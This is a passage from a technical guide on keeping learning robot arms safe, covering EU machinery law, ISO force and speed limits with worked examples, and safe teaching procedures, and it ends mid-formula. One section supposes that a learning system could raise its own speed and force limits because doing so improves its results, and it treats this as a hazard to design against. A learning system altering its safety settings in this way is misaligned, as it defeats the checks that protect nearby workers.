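In the EU, the wording of the envelope will have legal consequences under the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027. Its Annex III contains the safety requirements that a manufacturer must meet. A robot arm sold alone is normally "partly completed machinery" because it cannot perform a specific application by itself. The integrator who turns it into a working application will usually count as the manufacturer of the finished machine.

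The manufacturer has to determine the limits of the machine, including its intended use and its reasonably foreseeable misuse. The regulation defines intended use by reference to the instructions, so the envelope belongs there. Leaving brackets out of the instructions is not enough, because foreseeable misuse covers whatever may result from "readily predictable human behaviour", and an assembler who has taught the arm one part will predictably try another. The manufacturer must take such misuse into account and, where it would create a risk, design the machine to prevent it. This is a legal argument for building an arm that rejects brackets rather than relying on a sentence in the manual.

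Three further requirements concern learning more directly:

- The risk assessment must include hazards that are foreseeable, when the machine goes on the market, as an "intended evolution" of its self-evolving behaviour.
- The control system of a self-evolving machine must not cause it to act beyond its "defined task and movement space".
- The control system of any machine must prevent changes to settings or rules, by the machine or by operators, that could lead to hazardous situations. This includes changes during the learning phase.

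The last of these does not forbid learning, since it covers only hazardous changes. What counts as a rule is less clear. In one place, the regulation puts the ban in the same clause as the limits of the safety functions, which suggests that it protects things like the maximum speed. It then repeats the ban without mentioning safety functions, so the ban may also cover a learned policy, which is a set of rules for movement. In that case, the manufacturer must also prevent the assembler from teaching a dangerous path even when all the speed and force limits stay in place, which would be much harder to guarantee.

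The requirement on edges covers only accessible parts of the machinery. A bracket is a workpiece, so the manufacturer has to deal with the bracket's edge through the general duty to assess risks.

#### Whether a "defined task" can be a class of tasks

The regulation does not define "defined task". If the term meant one fixed job, teaching the machine a new job would always take it outside its defined task, and the task envelope would have no legal use.

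Several provisions suggest a broader meaning. Under the regulation, operators are expected to change settings and rules during a learning phase, and manufacturers are expected to assess an intended evolution. In a similar case, the regulation lets a manufacturer describe a class of tools. The instructions must give the essential characteristics of the tools that may be fitted, and many tools can share those characteristics.

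The strongest counterargument is that evolution may mean changes in how a machine does its job, not in which job it does. A robot could learn to pick housings faster, or from a more crowded bin, without getting a new task. The definition of machinery also refers to parts joined "for a specific application", and a purpose described as "moves anything anywhere" is hardly specific.

A class of tasks seems compatible with the regulation if its boundary is definite enough for somebody to tell whether a given task falls inside it. "Moving listed rounded plastic parts under 400 grams between the bin and the fixture on bench 3" is definite enough, but "general handling" is not. This is an interpretation that no court or final guidance has confirmed. The Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) record that in April an editorial group was still drafting the official guide to the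 regulation in five subgroups. According to the compliance firm IBF Solutions, draft chapters on Annex III are available but may still change. Manufacturers cannot rely on a technical standard either, because harmonised standards on AI under the regulation did not yet exist in August, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

#### Whether a frozen model is self-evolving

The rule about the defined task applies only to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic", another phrase the regulation does not define. A policy that keeps updating itself while the robot works clearly qualifies. It is harder to say whether a frozen model, whose parameters stay fixed after training, also qualifies.

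The testing company Intertek reads the phrase broadly. Its *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* says that a model with fixed parameters may still count if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. In a longer article, Intertek (2025) acknowledges that most models no longer learn in use, but argues that a system's capability to adapt matters under the regulation, not only when it learned. Intertek sells compliance services for such systems, so the broad reading suits its business. But the reading also has a safety justification, because a model with fixed parameters can still produce a path that no assessor has seen.

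The law professor Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, treats the phrase as a term for self-learning. He describes the regulation as limiting self-learning to prevent unauthorised or unexpected behaviour, and gives the example of a robot that gets better at avoiding obstacles with experience. He does not say whether the phrase covers frozen models, but they fit his description less well. The regulation's wording also gives some support to a narrower reading. Its list of high-risk products refers to "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and the words "self-evolving behaviour" would add almost nothing if every trained model were self-evolving.

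The dispute matters less for a robot that workers can teach, because each lesson changes its policy, even if the policy is frozen between lessons, and the manufacturer sold it with that ability. The assembler causes the change, which could be a reason to say that the robot does not evolve by itself, but the robot's software turns the lesson into a new policy, and the regulation also covers "partially" self-evolving behaviour. A manufacturer would be wise to assume that the rule applies, especially as a sound envelope already keeps the arm within its defined task. Simple replay of a recorded path is probably outside the rule, because the controller learns nothing beyond the recording.

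The question matters more for the check at the boundary, because anything that keeps brackets away from the arm to prevent cuts performs a safety function. If a self-evolving system uses machine learning to perform that function, it falls into a category that requires the involvement of a notified body, an independent assessment organisation, as the Machinery Expert Group notes. On Intertek's reading, this category could include a frozen camera model that distinguishes brackets from housings. A bar code and a scale would avoid this requirement, which is another reason for a small workshop to prefer them.

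### Approving changes in advance

An envelope is a way of approving changes before anyone makes them, and other fields of regulation have tried this too. The EU's AI Act normally requires a new conformity assessment when somebody substantially modifies a high-risk AI system. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43* makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to these systems do not count as a substantial modification if the provider had already determined them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

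The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes the changes allowed under the exception as adaptations in how a system carries out its functions. If the intended purpose changes, the system counts as new and needs a new assessment. Whether a new part changes a robot's purpose depends on how the provider originally worded that purpose. A robot "for placing housings" would get a new purpose with the first different part, but one "for placing listed rounded plastic parts" would not. The wider wording only helps if the provider has assessed the robot for that wider purpose.

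Robot makers can use Article 43 only as a model, because the European Union removed machinery from the article's scope in July 2026. The Machinery Regulation has a looser equivalent. Its definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned, but the regulation does not set out what a plan must contain.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone into more detail for medical software. Under a 2022 law, the agency can authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device, and the maker can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan for AI software contain a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol is the most useful part to adopt for robots,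 because a robot can learn a permitted task badly. A task envelope limits what the assembler may teach, but each kind of permitted change also needs a test and a pass mark.

The workshop differs from the FDA's scheme in who makes the change. Under the scheme, the manufacturer's engineers retrain the software and run the tests, whereas in the workshop an assembler teaches the robot in the middle of a shift. The plan therefore has to work without an expert present, which requires simpler tests and a smaller range of changes.

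### An envelope for the workshop

The integrator might write the following envelope for the arm that handles the housings. The values are illustrative, and the speed and force settings would come from measurements at the bench.

| Choice | What the assembler may teach | How the workshop checks it | The bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of part | Rigid plastic parts on the integrator's list | The arm reads a code on the bin and refuses a bin without a listed code | Outside: metal and not on the list |
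| Edges | No exposed edge with a radius under 2 mm | The integrator inspects a sample before listing the part | Outside |
| Mass | Up to 400 g | A scale under the bin compares the weight of one part with the list | May be inside |
| Temperature | Room temperature | Parts come only from the storage rack | Inside |
| Contents | None: no containers, open or closed | The integrator lists no containers | Inside |
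| Tool | The present gripper, with its rounded fingers and validated grip force | The controller identifies the gripper and locks the force | Inside, but the edge sticks out beyond the fingers |
| Movement space | Between bin and fixture on this bench, never above chest height or over the walkway | A safety function stops the arm at the boundary, with a margin for the longest listed part | Inside, if the bin stays where it is |
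| Speed and contact force | Up to the limits validated for the worst listed part | Safety functions that the assembler cannot change | The limits hold, but nobody validated them for a sharp edge |
| People | Trained assemblers at the bench | A scanner stops the arm when somebody comes from the walkway | Inside, although the training did not cover sharp parts |
| Anything unknown | Nothing | The arm stays still, shows the reason and gives the integrator's number | Refused |

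The bracket meets about half of these conditions, and an arm that checked only mass, space and speed would accept it. It fails the condition on edges, which no sensor at the bench measures. The workshop therefore relies on the list to exclude the bracket, which works only if the integrator has looked at a sample.

If the firm needs the arm to handle brackets, the integrator can write a second envelope for edged parts, with its own gripper and safeguards. The assembler could then teach the arm to move any listed bracket, at a pace that suits them.

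The weakest point in the first envelope is the code, because it identifies only the bin, not the parts inside. Somebody short of containers could tip brackets into an empty housing bin. The scale would detect this if a bracket and a housing differ noticeably in weight, but it can weigh a single part only after the arm has lifted one out, when the edge is already next to the assembler's hands. The integrator could instead have the assembler weigh one part on a separate scale before each lesson and each refill. This is safer, but people may skip it on a busy day unless the arm will not start without it.

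## Speed, distance and force limits that hold for any task

If somebody tips brackets into a housing bin and the assembler skips the weighing, the arm will pick up a part that nobody has assessed. The assembler then depends on safety functions that monitor the arm's speed, position and force whatever it carries. Power and force limiting keeps the force and pressure of any contact with a person below set limits. Speed and separation monitoring keeps the arm slow enough that it can always stop before reaching a person, and halts it when necessary.

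Neither function needs to recognise objects such as brackets. However, the integrator bases their settings on the mass of the load, the shape of the surfaces and how the arm stops, and a new task can change all three.

### How much force and pressure a person can take

The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study that pressed a metal probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 people and recorded the pressure at which it began to hurt. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications on injuries and lie below the lowest grade of a standard injury scale. DGUV lists both sets. ISO adopted them in TS 15066 and, according to Hartmann and colleagues, moved them unchanged to Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025.

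A robot may press with up to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, on a hand trapped against something solid. The pressure limit ranges from 190 newtons per square centimetre on the back of the non-dominant hand to 300 on the forefinger pad of the dominant hand. Both limits double for a brief impact if the hand can recoil. DGUV lists no such increase for the face and skull.

Contact within the limits can still hurt. Zimmermann (2024) notes in *Occupational Safety in Collaborative Robot Applications* that the pressure limits correspond to the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds. About three quarters of the people in the study would therefore have begun to feel pain at or below the permitted pressure.

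### From a force limit to a speed limit

The force of a collision depends on the arm's speed before impact, so the integrator can turn the force limit into a speed limit. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) give the derivation in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, treating the arm as a mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part as a mass m_H at rest, and the flesh between them as a spring of stiffness k.

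1. The spring is most compressed when the arm and the body part move at the same speed. Because momentum is conserved, that speed is m_R v / (m_R + m_H).
2. The two masses now have less kinetic energy than the arm had before the collision. The difference is ½μv², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H) is the combined mass of robot and body part.
3. The missing energy is in the spring, and a spring under a force F stores F²/2k.
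4. Setting ½μv² equal to F²/2k, with F at its limit, gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F / √(μk)

TS 15066 reaches the same formula by assuming that the arm and the body part do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary, because the force peaks before any rebound begins.

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) gives ISO's values for the hand as a mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre. ISO estimates the robot's mass as the payload, including the tool, plus half the moving mass of the arm.

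A trapped hand can't move away, so it acts in the formula like an infinitely heavy one. The combined mass μ then equals the robot's mass, and the permitted speed falls sharply. Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO lowers the force limit for a trapped body part but leaves the masses in the formula unchanged. They recommend the stricter calculation wherever a body part could be trapped.

### The housing and the bracket

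Suppose the moving parts of the workshop's arm weigh 20 kilograms, a housing weighs 0.5 kilograms (the envelope's 400-gram limit, rounded up) and a heavy bracket weighs 2 kilograms. For simplicity, the example leaves out the gripper's weight, which a real calculation would add to the payload.

The robot's mass is 20/2 + 0.5 = 10.5 kilograms with the housing and 12 kilograms with the bracket. If the housing hits a hand that is free to recoil:

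μ = (10.5 × 0.6) / (10.5 + 0.6) = 0.568 kg

v = 280 / √(0.568 × 75,000) = 1.36 m/s

With the bracket, μ rises to 0.571 kilograms and the permitted speed falls to 1.35 metres per second. The payload is four times as heavy, but the limit changes by less than half a percent because μ cannot exceed the mass of the hand. For a trapped hand, the limit falls by about 6%.

The edge of the bracket has a much larger effect. The permitted force is either the force limit or the pressure limit multiplied by the contact area, whichever is lower. The table uses the lowest pressure limit for the hand and, as in the earlier illustration, assumed skin contact areas of 2 square centimetres for the housing and 0.1 for the edge.

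| | Housing | Flat side of the bracket | Edge of the bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact area | 2 cm² | 2 cm² | 0.1 cm² |
| Permitted force, free hand | 280 N | 280 N | 38 N |
| Permitted speed, free hand | 1.36 m/s | 1.35 m/s | 0.18 m/s |
| Permitted force, trapped hand | 140 N | 140 N | 19 N |
| Permitted speed, trapped hand | 0.16 m/s | 0.15 m/s | 0.02 m/s |

Pressure becomes the binding limit once the contact area is smaller than 140/190, or about 0.74 square centimetres. Below that, halving the area halves the permitted speed. Once force is the binding limit, DGUV's rules don't allow a higher speed for a larger contact area, because a large or padded surface can overload deeper tissue even when the pressure on the skin is low. Zanella and colleagues, in contrast, suggest that doubling the contact area would let the arm move twice as fast.

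At two centimetres per second, the arm would be useless for production, and even that speed would not be known to be safe. The Mainz study used a blunt probe, which *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) describes as a flat surface of 1.4 square centimetres with rounded edges. Its blunt shape means the results show the pressure at which contact starts to hurt, but not when an edge would start to cut. The calculation also uses average pressure, but the limits apply to peak pressure, which is higher at a corner or a burr. The integrator should therefore blunt or cover the edge rather than use the result as a speed setting.

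Near the fixture, the speed limits for a trapped hand apply even if the hand is free at first. An arm carrying the bracket at 1.35 metres per second has about 11 joules of kinetic energy, and the hand absorbs only about 0.5 joules of it in the initial impact. Zanella and colleagues warn that the remaining energy can cause further movement after the impact. That movement could push the hand against the fixture.

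### What contact measurements show

The formula is only an estimate, so ISO requires the integrator to measure. DGUV's method uses a device with a force sensor, a way of recording pressure and a spring as stiff as the body part it represents. The integrator fixes the device where a hand could be, runs the robot's arm into it and compares the readings with the limits. If a hand could be trapped there, the steady force must stay below 140 newtons, but the first peak may reach twice that. ISO published a separate test method for these measurements, *Robotics — Collaborative applications* (2023).

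In *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020) drove two robot arms down onto a force-measuring device more than 400 times each, at different speeds and places. For a trapped hand, the ISO formula would have limited the arms to 0.13 and 0.16 metres per second. The measured force varied by more than 100% across the workspace and was generally lower further from the base and higher up.

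When one of the arms, a UR10e, moves at 0.3 metres per second, the ISO formula predicts a force of about 320 newtons on a hand that cannot move away, anywhere in the tested area. Their fitted equation gives about 210 newtons at the far, high corner of that area and more than 500, the most the device could record, at the near, low corner. The ISO formula would therefore slow the arm unnecessarily at the far corner and allow too much force at the near one.

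This weakens the idea that a single speed limit is safe for every task. If the assembler teaches the arm to use a bin closer to its base, the arm may hit harder at the same speed with the same part. The integrator should therefore measure where the arm hits hardest within its permitted movement space, which may not be where it was working on the day of the assessment.

Measurements can also justify a higher speed. Svarny and colleagues found that the UR10e never kept clamping the device after impact, so the stricter limit for a trapped hand might not be necessary for that arm with those settings. In *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022), a padded skin that triggered an emergency stop allowed a speed of 0.45 metres per second, compared with 0.13 under the formula. A skin on the arm would not help with the bracket, though, because the bracket's edge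 sticks out in front of the skin.

### Setting the limits automatically

A model that predicts force could avoid the need to repeat hundreds of measurements after every lesson. Svarny and colleagues fitted their model to 27 combinations of place and speed, then tested it on combinations they had held back. It underestimated the force by at most 4% for the UR10e and about 9% for the other arm. They suggest adding 10% to each prediction and using the result to calculate the highest safe speed.

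An integrator could make such a map once, with the heaviest listed part, and have the controller look up the speed limit at each point of a taught path. This would suit robots that non-experts teach, because the map covers paths that nobody has taught yet. But Svarny and colleagues tested only downward movements, without a payload and against one kind of blunt contact, so an integrator would have to extend the map to sideways movements and real parts before relying on it.

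Other researchers calculate the robot's mass more precisely. In a collision, an arm behaves as if it were heavier or lighter depending on its posture and the direction of the blow. Zanella and colleagues give the formula for this effective mass:

m = 1 / (uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u)

Here u is the direction of the impact, M describes how the arm's mass resists movement at each joint, and J relates the movement of the joints to the movement of the contact point. A controller can evaluate the formula continuously and let the arm move faster in postures where it would hit more lightly. The accuracy of the result depends on the model of the arm and its payload, and Zanella and colleagues name variable payloads as a source of error.

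Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi go further and program the arm to respond to a push as if it were lighter, which allowed higher speeds in their simulations. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) describes a controller that keeps the energy of a possible collision below F²/2k, which is only 0.13 joules for a trapped hand. The drawback of these methods is that protection depends on the controller as well as on the arm's weight and speed, so the controller would need to be as dependable as any other safety function.

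*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) criticises most force-limiting methods for assuming that contact is always possible, an assumption that slows the arm even when everyone is far away. An arm that can detect where people are can move faster when no one is near.

### How far away a person has to be

Speed and separation monitoring uses a scanner or camera to measure the distance to the nearest person. The arm must begin stopping while the person is still far enough away for it to come to rest before contact. TS 15066, in the definitions reproduced by Certifico, calls the shortest permissible distance between a person and any hazardous moving part of the robot the protective separation distance.

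Four things use up the distance:

- The person keeps walking while the system reacts and the arm stops. At walking speed v_h, reaction time t_r and stopping time t_s, the person covers v_h(t_r + t_s).
- The arm keeps moving at its speed v_r until the system reacts, which adds v_r t_r.
- The arm covers a further distance d_s while it brakes.
- The measurements have errors, and a hand can reach past the sensor's boundary before the sensor detects it. An allowance C covers both.

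The required distance is the sum:

S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s + C

For the workshop, assume a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, an arm moving at 1.0 metre per second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a stopping time of 0.3 seconds, a stopping distance of 0.15 metres and allowances of 0.2 metres:

S = 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.09 m

Most of this distance, 0.64 metres, comes from the person's movement. Slowing the arm therefore has a limited effect unless the arm also stops sooner. Somebody running towards the bench could still reach the arm before it stops.

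An assembler with both hands at the fixture is much closer than 1.09 metres, so separation monitoring would keep the arm stopped for most of the shift. It suits the walkway behind the arm better, so the integrator could use it there for passers-by, use force limiting for the assembler, and let the arm move faster when the bench is empty.

Separation monitoring is the better protection against sharp parts because the arm should stop before it touches anyone, so the bracket's edge does not affect the calculation. The bracket's weight matters more here than in the contact formula, since a heavier load can take longer to stop. If the stopping time rose to 0.4 seconds and the stopping distance to 0.2 metres, the required distance would be 1.30 metres. This distance must be measured from the end of the part, not from the gripper.

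According to Hartmann and colleagues, the formula for the separation distance is now in a binding annex of ISO 10218-2:2025. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the companion standard for robot manufacturers, also adds safety functions that limit an arm's stopping time and stopping distance. These functions are particularly useful for a robot that learns new tasks, because the integrator can calculate the separation distance from the limits without knowing the arm's path. For arms without such functions, the manufacturer has to supply stopping data at 33%, 66% and 100% of speed, load and extension. The integrator should use the worst figures that a taught task could reach.

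### Payload and tool settings

Many arms have no sensor at the point of contact. Instead, the controller calculates how much effort each joint should need to move the arm and its load, and treats any difference from the measured effort as an outside force. This works only if someone has entered the weight of the load.

If the arm picks up a 2-kilogram bracket while the setting is still 0.5 kilograms, the extra 1.5 kilograms pull the gripper down with about 15 newtons that the controller does not account for. If the arm then presses a hand against the bench, the hand pushes the gripper up, and the two forces partly cancel out. The controller registers about 15 newtons less than the hand is bearing, so an arm set to stop at 140 newtons would stop at about 155. With a limit of 19 newtons for a sharp edge, it would stop at about 34, nearly double the limit.

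The payload setting has to match the load, which changes every time the gripper opens or closes. Setting the heaviest permitted payload for every job is cautious for calculating speed, but when the real part is lighter, the error in the force reading reverses, and the reading leaves out some of the force of an upward push. In an ordinary program, the programmer writes an instruction that updates the payload after each grasp. An assembler who demonstrates a task will not know that this instruction is needed, so the teaching software has to add it.

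The tool setting, which defines the position of the tool's working point, can go wrong in a similar way. The controller may monitor speed and position only at that point. If the gripper holds a strip that extends 30 centimetres beyond it and the wrist turns at 57 degrees per second, the far end moves at 0.3 metres per second relative to the gripper. The controller could measure almost no movement at the working point while the end of the strip moves at twice the speed permitted for a trapped hand.

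The integration standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), has separate clauses on both settings. In the workshop, the integrator could store each listed part's weight and length with its code, so that the arm loads those values when it reads the code on the bin. If brackets were in a housing bin, the arm would use the settings for a housing unless the controller compared the measured load with the expected one after each grasp.

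### Why the learning system must not change the safety settings

A learning system improves at whatever its designers reward or its teacher corrects. A speed limit worsens its results if finishing sooner would improve them, and a force limit does the same when it stops the arm halfway through pushing a tight part into a fixture. A system that could change these limits might raise them during training because doing so improved its results, and the assembler would notice only that the task had started to work.

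The safe arrangement is to let the policy command movements and have a separate safety controller stop the arm if a movement breaks a limit. The policy can read the limits, which helps it plan movements within them, but it can't change them.

ISO 10218-2:2025 supports this separation. Like TS 15066, it requires the safety settings to be protected against unauthorised changes, and Hartmann and colleagues report that the new edition adds a checksum. This is a short code that the controller calculates from all the settings, so changing any setting almost always changes the code. The integrator records the code after validation, and the workshop can check at the start of each shift that it still matches. The new edition also requires a cyber threat assessment, because someone who broke into the controller over the network could switch off a safety function.

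Payload and tool settings are an exception because they have to change with the task. The teaching software needs some access to them, but it can be limited to choosing from a list that the integrator has checked. A checksum can confirm that nobody has altered the list, but not that the software chose the right entry.

### How dependable a safety function has to be

A speed limit is useful only if the function that monitors it rarely fails. Engineers grade the dependability of safety functions by performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest), or by safety integrity level (SIL). The safety functions of most industrial arms have to reach performance level d or SIL 2.

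Robots traditionally met this requirement with a design that keeps a single fault from disabling the function, typically two channels that check each other. According to Ferraro and colleagues, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 also accepts a probability of dangerous failure below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That limit equals an average of one dangerous failure in about 250 years of continuous operation.

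Small, weak robots may use simpler safety functions, with performance level b, if the arm has a moving mass of at most 10 kilograms, a top speed of at most 0.25 metres per second and a maximum force of at most 50 newtons. The workshop's 20-kilogram arm is too heavy. Ferraro and colleagues calculate that 50 newtons over the smallest test area, half a square centimetre, produces 100 newtons per square centimetre, which is below every pain limit in the Mainz study. But on the edge of the bracket, the same force would produce 500 newtons per square centimetre, so even the weakest class of robot can exceed the limits when it holds a sharp part.

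The performance level applies to the whole chain, from the sensor to the part that stops. Ferraro and colleagues describe a protective stop that needs both an arm with level b and a gripper with level c. If their failure rates are unknown, the whole function can reach only level b. The workshop's bin reader and scale form such a chain, and an ordinary bar-code reader may be its weakest part.

These grades describe how rarely a function fails to do what its settings require, not whether the settings suit the task.

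### Injuries that these limits do not prevent

The arm's limits do not control the gripper's jaws. *Test Gripper for Limiting Physical Interaction Energy* (2021), a test procedure from the European robot-safety project COVR, covers a case in which an operator reaches into a closing gripper to straighten the part. The jaw can trap the hand against the part while the arm stands still. The envelope's limit on grip force must be low enough to prevent injury in this case, even if a heavier part needs a tighter grip.

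A stopped arm can keep a hand trapped, so DGUV requires a way for people to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the brakes. The assembler must be able to reach the switch with one hand caught in the fixture, so moving the fixture for a new task may put the switch out of reach.

Even a weak robot can be dangerous when it holds a sharp object. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Nelson Shea asks whether it would be acceptable for such a robot to handle a knife. The present limits cover pressing and hitting, but cuts often happen when an edge slides along the skin. A draft ISO report on contact with all kinds of machinery, *Safety of machinery* (2025), treats sliding as a separate group, but the draft went back to the committee in February 2026.

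A slow, gentle touch from a hot part may be worse than a quick bump, because a burn depends on both the temperature and how long the contact lasts. ISO 10218-2:2025 refers to a different standard for hot surfaces.

Dropped loads are the clearest example of how a small change in the contact limit can come with a large change in risk. A 2-kilogram bracket that falls one metre lands with about 20 joules, four times as much as the housing. A hand resting on the bench would have to absorb nearly all of that, while the limit for a brief blow to the hand corresponds to about half a joule. The bracket could also land on a foot, for which DGUV's table has no limit. Protection has to come from a gripper that keeps its hold when the power fails and from a path that does not carry heavy parts over people.

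Stopping the arm can cause some of these injuries. A sudden stop can shake a part loose from the gripper or spill an open container, so when a scanner stops the arm to protect a passer-by, solvent might splash that person.

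## Keeping people safe while the robot is being taught

The limits on speed, force and distance also apply during a lesson, but the assembler is more exposed than in normal production because they may be holding the arm or leaning over the fixture, and the arm does not yet do the task reliably. The risk assessment therefore needs to cover teaching separately, with its own hazards and protective measures.

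### Accidents outside normal production

Robot accidents often happen during work other than the normal job. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, classified 369 accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. About 43% happened during maintenance and 11% during installation or preparation. The other 46% happened while the robot was in operation, but mostly during "abnormal jobs", such as removing a foreign object without stopping the robot properly. An assembler teaching a robot does much the same thing when reaching in to straighten a housing after the robot's failed attempt.

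American records show a similar pattern. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) counts 41 deaths, and the accident descriptions mention maintenance in 24 of them. Seventeen of those 24 give the type of maintenance, and in 12 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine* (Anandan, 2015) reports a separate search of OSHA's incident reports that found 37 accidents over 30 years, 27 of them fatal. A project manager at a robot integrator told Anandan that most accidents happen during troubleshooting or programming, and that people hurrying to restart production put themselves in danger to make a quick correction.

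*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved only medical care or at most seven days off work. Open wounds and bruises were the most common diagnoses. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 54 severe accidents involving stationary robots between 2015 and 2022, which mainly caused finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso.

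None of these studies gives a separate count for teaching, and none reports the hours people spent on each activity, which are needed to calculate risk per hour. Preparation accounted for 11% of accidents with the Korean robots. If it also took up 11% of the time people spent around them, it would be no more dangerous per hour than average, but if it took up only 2%, it would be more than five times as dangerous.

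The records also contain little information about robots that learn. Most of the deaths that Layne studied appear to have involved traditional industrial robots. Suresh and colleagues classified three quarters of the Ohio claims as collaborative, but their category covers applications such as welding and material handling. Their data also begin years before force-limited arms became common, so the three-quarters figure is not an injury rate for arms like the one in the workshop. The studies justify treating teaching as hazardous work, but they cannot show whether a learning robot makes it more or less hazardous.

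OSHA's *Guidelines for Robotics Safety* (1987) lists an accident in which a robot's arm moved erratically during programming and struck the operator. OSHA's current manual, *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, describes a similar accident, possibly the same one, and suggests it may have happened because the worker didn't know what movements to expect, had a poor view, or had no enabling device. Not knowing what movements to expect is normal with a learned policy, because nobody knows exactly how the arm will move on its first attempt.

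### Protections for a person within reach

People working on a machine usually protect themselves by disconnecting the power and locking the switch. That does not work for teaching a robot, because the programmer needs it switched on. Robot makers therefore provide a manual mode, in which the arm moves slowly and only while a person allows it.

In manual mode, the programmer holds a three-position enabling device. The arm can move only while the device is in its middle position, so it stops if the programmer lets go or squeezes hard, as a startled person might. One robot manual, *Safety, Operation Panel, Teach Pendant*, requires programmers to release the device whenever the robot does not need to move, to take the control unit with them when they go near the robot so that nobody else can start it, and to keep other workers out of the robot's reach. Another manual, *Precautions*, calls for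 written rules on teaching speed and on the signals to use when several people work together.

The speed limit in manual mode is 250 millimetres per second, a limit OSHA cited in 1987. OSHA applies it to every part of the application, including the far end of a long workpiece. The limit is meant to give people time to get out of the way, but contact at that speed can still harm them. By the collision formula used for the workshop's arm, a housing moving that fast would press a trapped hand with about 220 newtons, above the 140-newton limit.

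The assembler may not have time to move out of the way either. If the assembler takes half a second to react, the arm travels 12.5 centimetres before it begins to stop, enough to close a 10-centimetre gap between the gripper and the fixture. At 50 millimetres per second, it would travel 2.5 centimetres and press with about 44 newtons. The integrator should therefore set a teaching speed near the fixture that is much lower than the general limit. This is even more important for force-limited arms that have no enabling device.

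Hand guiding lets the assembler set the pace, and the arm should stop when the assembler stops moving it. OSHA describes a related function, hand-guided control, in which a worker steers the arm in automatic mode while pressing a hold-to-run switch. That function is for production, such as placing a heavy box on a truck. A teaching function that feels the same may not have the same safety functions, so the integrator needs to check. The payload setting also matters, because an arm set for a lighter part than the one it is holding sinks as soon as the assembler stops supporting it.

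### Watching an attempt and correcting it

Manual mode is designed for a person to control each movement. But after a demonstration, the assembler will want to see the robot try the task, with the policy controlling its movements. The robot manual *Safe Working Procedures* describes a manual mode that activates the enabling device but blocks commands from a computer link. If the policy runs on a separate computer, as many do, an arm with this mode cannot attempt the task in it. The assembler would have to switch to automatic mode and lose the enabling device when the arm is least predictable.

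The integrator should therefore provide a mode for the robot's attempts at the task, in which the policy commands the arm but the reduced speed and the enabling device still apply. The table compares how well the usual protections suit each part of a lesson.

| Protection | Guiding by hand | Watching an attempt | Correcting the arm | Practice without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced speed | Suitable | Suitable, but may hide problems that appear at full speed | Suitable | Works, but practice takes longer |
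| Held enabling device | Works best with the switch on the guiding handle | Suitable: letting go ends the attempt | Leaves one hand for the correction | Fails, because nobody is holding it |
| Hand-guided control | Suitable | Does not apply, because the policy moves the arm | Suitable if the policy stops sending commands first | Does not apply |
| Limits on contact force | Help with blunt parts | Help with blunt parts | Help with blunt parts | Help if somebody walks in |
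| Fence or scanner | Cannot keep the teacher away | Suitable if the assembler watches from outside | Must let the teacher in and hold the arm still | The main protection |

Correcting the robot adds a hazard because the assembler and the policy may both move the arm at the same time. If the assembler pulls the gripper away from the fixture and lets go, a policy that is still active may drive the gripper straight back. The policy should therefore stop controlling the arm as soon as the assembler touches the guiding handle, and resume only when the assembler deliberately re-enables it.

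Teaching a robot involves switching repeatedly between manual and automatic mode. OSHA warns that some safeguards may be inactive in manual mode, so they must all be working again before the arm runs automatically. A conventional programmer might make this switch a few times per job, but an assembler who guides, watches and corrects the robot could make it dozens of times. If the assembler forgot to reactivate the safety scanner in 1% of switches, the chance of at least one mistake in 40 switches would be about 33%. The controller should reactivate the scanner automatically and prevent automatic operation until the scanner is active.

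The arm may also restart unexpectedly. In another accident OSHA describes, a worker cleaned a sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor sent a signal, and the robot resumed its path and struck the worker. A learned policy could do something similar if the assembler's hand blocks the camera and then moves away. Each new attempt should therefore require someone to press a start button that is out of the arm's reach. OSHA recommended the same arrangement for fenced robots in 1987, with a restart switch outside the fence.

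### Why trial and error is the hard case

In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions, receives a reward or penalty for each and gradually favours the actions that score well. In its simplest form, the robot keeps an estimate Q of how good an action is and updates it after each try:

Q ← Q + α (r − Q)

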